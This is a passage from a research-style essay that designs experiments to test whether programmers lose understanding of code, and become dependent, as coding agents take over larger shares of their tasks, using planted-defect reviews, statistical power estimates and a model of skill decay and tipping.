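An experiment could test whether programmers lose understanding at some level of automation. Suppose 250 programmers work with coding agents for three months, and researchers randomly assign 50 of them to each of five automation shares: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The agent does that share of the tasks, and the programmer does the rest by hand and reviews the agent's work. Random assignment matters because programmers differ so much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that the independence they gave agents varied much more from person to person than from one kind of task to another.

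At the end, every programmer reviews the same set of agent-written changes in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. The set contains eight planted defects among many correct changes. Some defects should be in the code and others in the commands that the agent asks to run, because people may check the two differently. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of the programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

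The researchers also ask the programmers to predict what the changed program will do with a given input, and to fix a fault without AI. If programmers miss 20 percent of the defects when they understand the code and 60 percent when they don't, the hypotheses predict these results:

| Hypothesis | Share 0.1 | Share 0.3 | Share 0.5 | Share 0.7 | Share 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady slope | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
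| S-curve | 20% | 20% | 21% | 59% | 60% |
| Step at 0.6 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

A gentler slope would produce a smaller rise, such as from 20 to 30 percent. To tell the steady slope from the step at a share of 0.5, the researchers need about 80 independent defects per group. If results from the same programmer have a correlation of 0.1, they need about 135 defects, or 17 programmers with eight each. With 50 programmers per group, they could measure each miss rate to within about 5 or 6 percentage points, which leaves some room to search for the break.

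The S-curve and the step would look the same, so a second experiment should focus on the range from 0.5 to 0.7. The agent could do 13, 14, 15, 16 or 17 of every 25 tasks, with a different group of programmers at each level. The S-curve predicts that the five groups will miss 23, 28, 40, 52 and 57 percent of the defects. The step predicts 20 percent in the first two groups and 60 percent in the others.

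Even if the average follows the S-curve, individual programmers' error rates could still jump at different points. To check, the researchers would look at the group at 0.6, where about half of the programmers would have passed their thresholds. If the individual jumps are real, the variance in the number of defects missed, out of 20 planted for each programmer, would be about twice as large as if everyone followed the same smooth curve.

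After the main test, everyone moves to a share of 0.1 for a month and then returns to their old share. If reduced situation awareness causes the step, the programmers who had been above the step should improve within days and get worse again soon after they return. If faded skill causes it, they should improve slowly. If they stop improving while they still miss far more than 20 percent, that would be evidence of hysteresis.

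The researchers could also offer some programmers a bonus for every defect they catch. A programmer who understands the code but hasn't been checking it should catch many more, while one who no longer understands it should improve much less. If the bonus removed the jump in errors, lost understanding would be a poor explanation for it.

### Testing for two stable outcomes

Testing for tipping requires another group, whose members choose what share of their tasks to delegate after the first month. During that month, the researchers could have half of them give the agent 15 percent of their tasks and the other half 35 percent. If there is one stable outcome, the two halves should become more alike. If there are two, the gap should widen, and after a year most people should be either skilled programmers who delegate little or dependent ones who delegate nearly everything.

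Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their model from data like these. In each period, researchers record the share of tasks a person delegates and the quality of the work they do alone. People may keep the easy tasks for themselves, so researchers should also give them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Researchers can then use the changes between periods to estimate how quickly skill fades and how strongly people respond when the AI outperforms them. From these estimates, they can calculate the dividing line between the two outcomes and predict which side each person is on.

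Huang and Vishnoi illustrate this with invented data for one person, who does 50 tasks in each of four periods. The person's delegation rises from 20 to 38 percent, and their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The fitted dividing line is below 10 percent delegation at the person's initial skill, so the model predicts they will become dependent.

Real data would be much noisier. If the person does 40 tasks alone in the first period and the loss on each task has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate of skill has a standard error of about 0.026, which is larger than the 0.02 drop by the second period. Researchers would need many more tasks or many more people. They would also need people on both sides of the dividing line, because a model with a single outcome fits one person's steady decline as well as a model with a dividing line does.

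The model makes three predictions:

- People above the dividing line should delegate more and lose skill, and people below it should do the opposite.
- For people near the line, a small change early on, such as getting AI later or having to practise without it, should sometimes change the long-run outcome.
- A better AI should lower the line, so that more people become dependent.

Huang and Vishnoi say it would count against their explanation if a person's predicted side of the line didn't indicate their later skill, if early reliance made no difference among people with the same initial skill, or if a better AI didn't move the line as expected. The second test is weak, because early reliance should reduce later skill for a while in almost any model where people forget. Checking whether small early differences grow or shrink would be more informative.

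Park and colleagues' fit to school mathematics scores can't show whether error rises gradually or jumps. Their equation did better than a straight line by 4.4 points on AIC and better than exponential decay by 4.6, a larger margin than its lead over the best smooth curve. But they took the amount of delegation from data on phones and internet use, so the fit left out the part of the model in which people delegate more as they fall behind. Without that part, the remaining equation has only one stable level of capability, so even a perfect fit would not have been evidence for a threshold.
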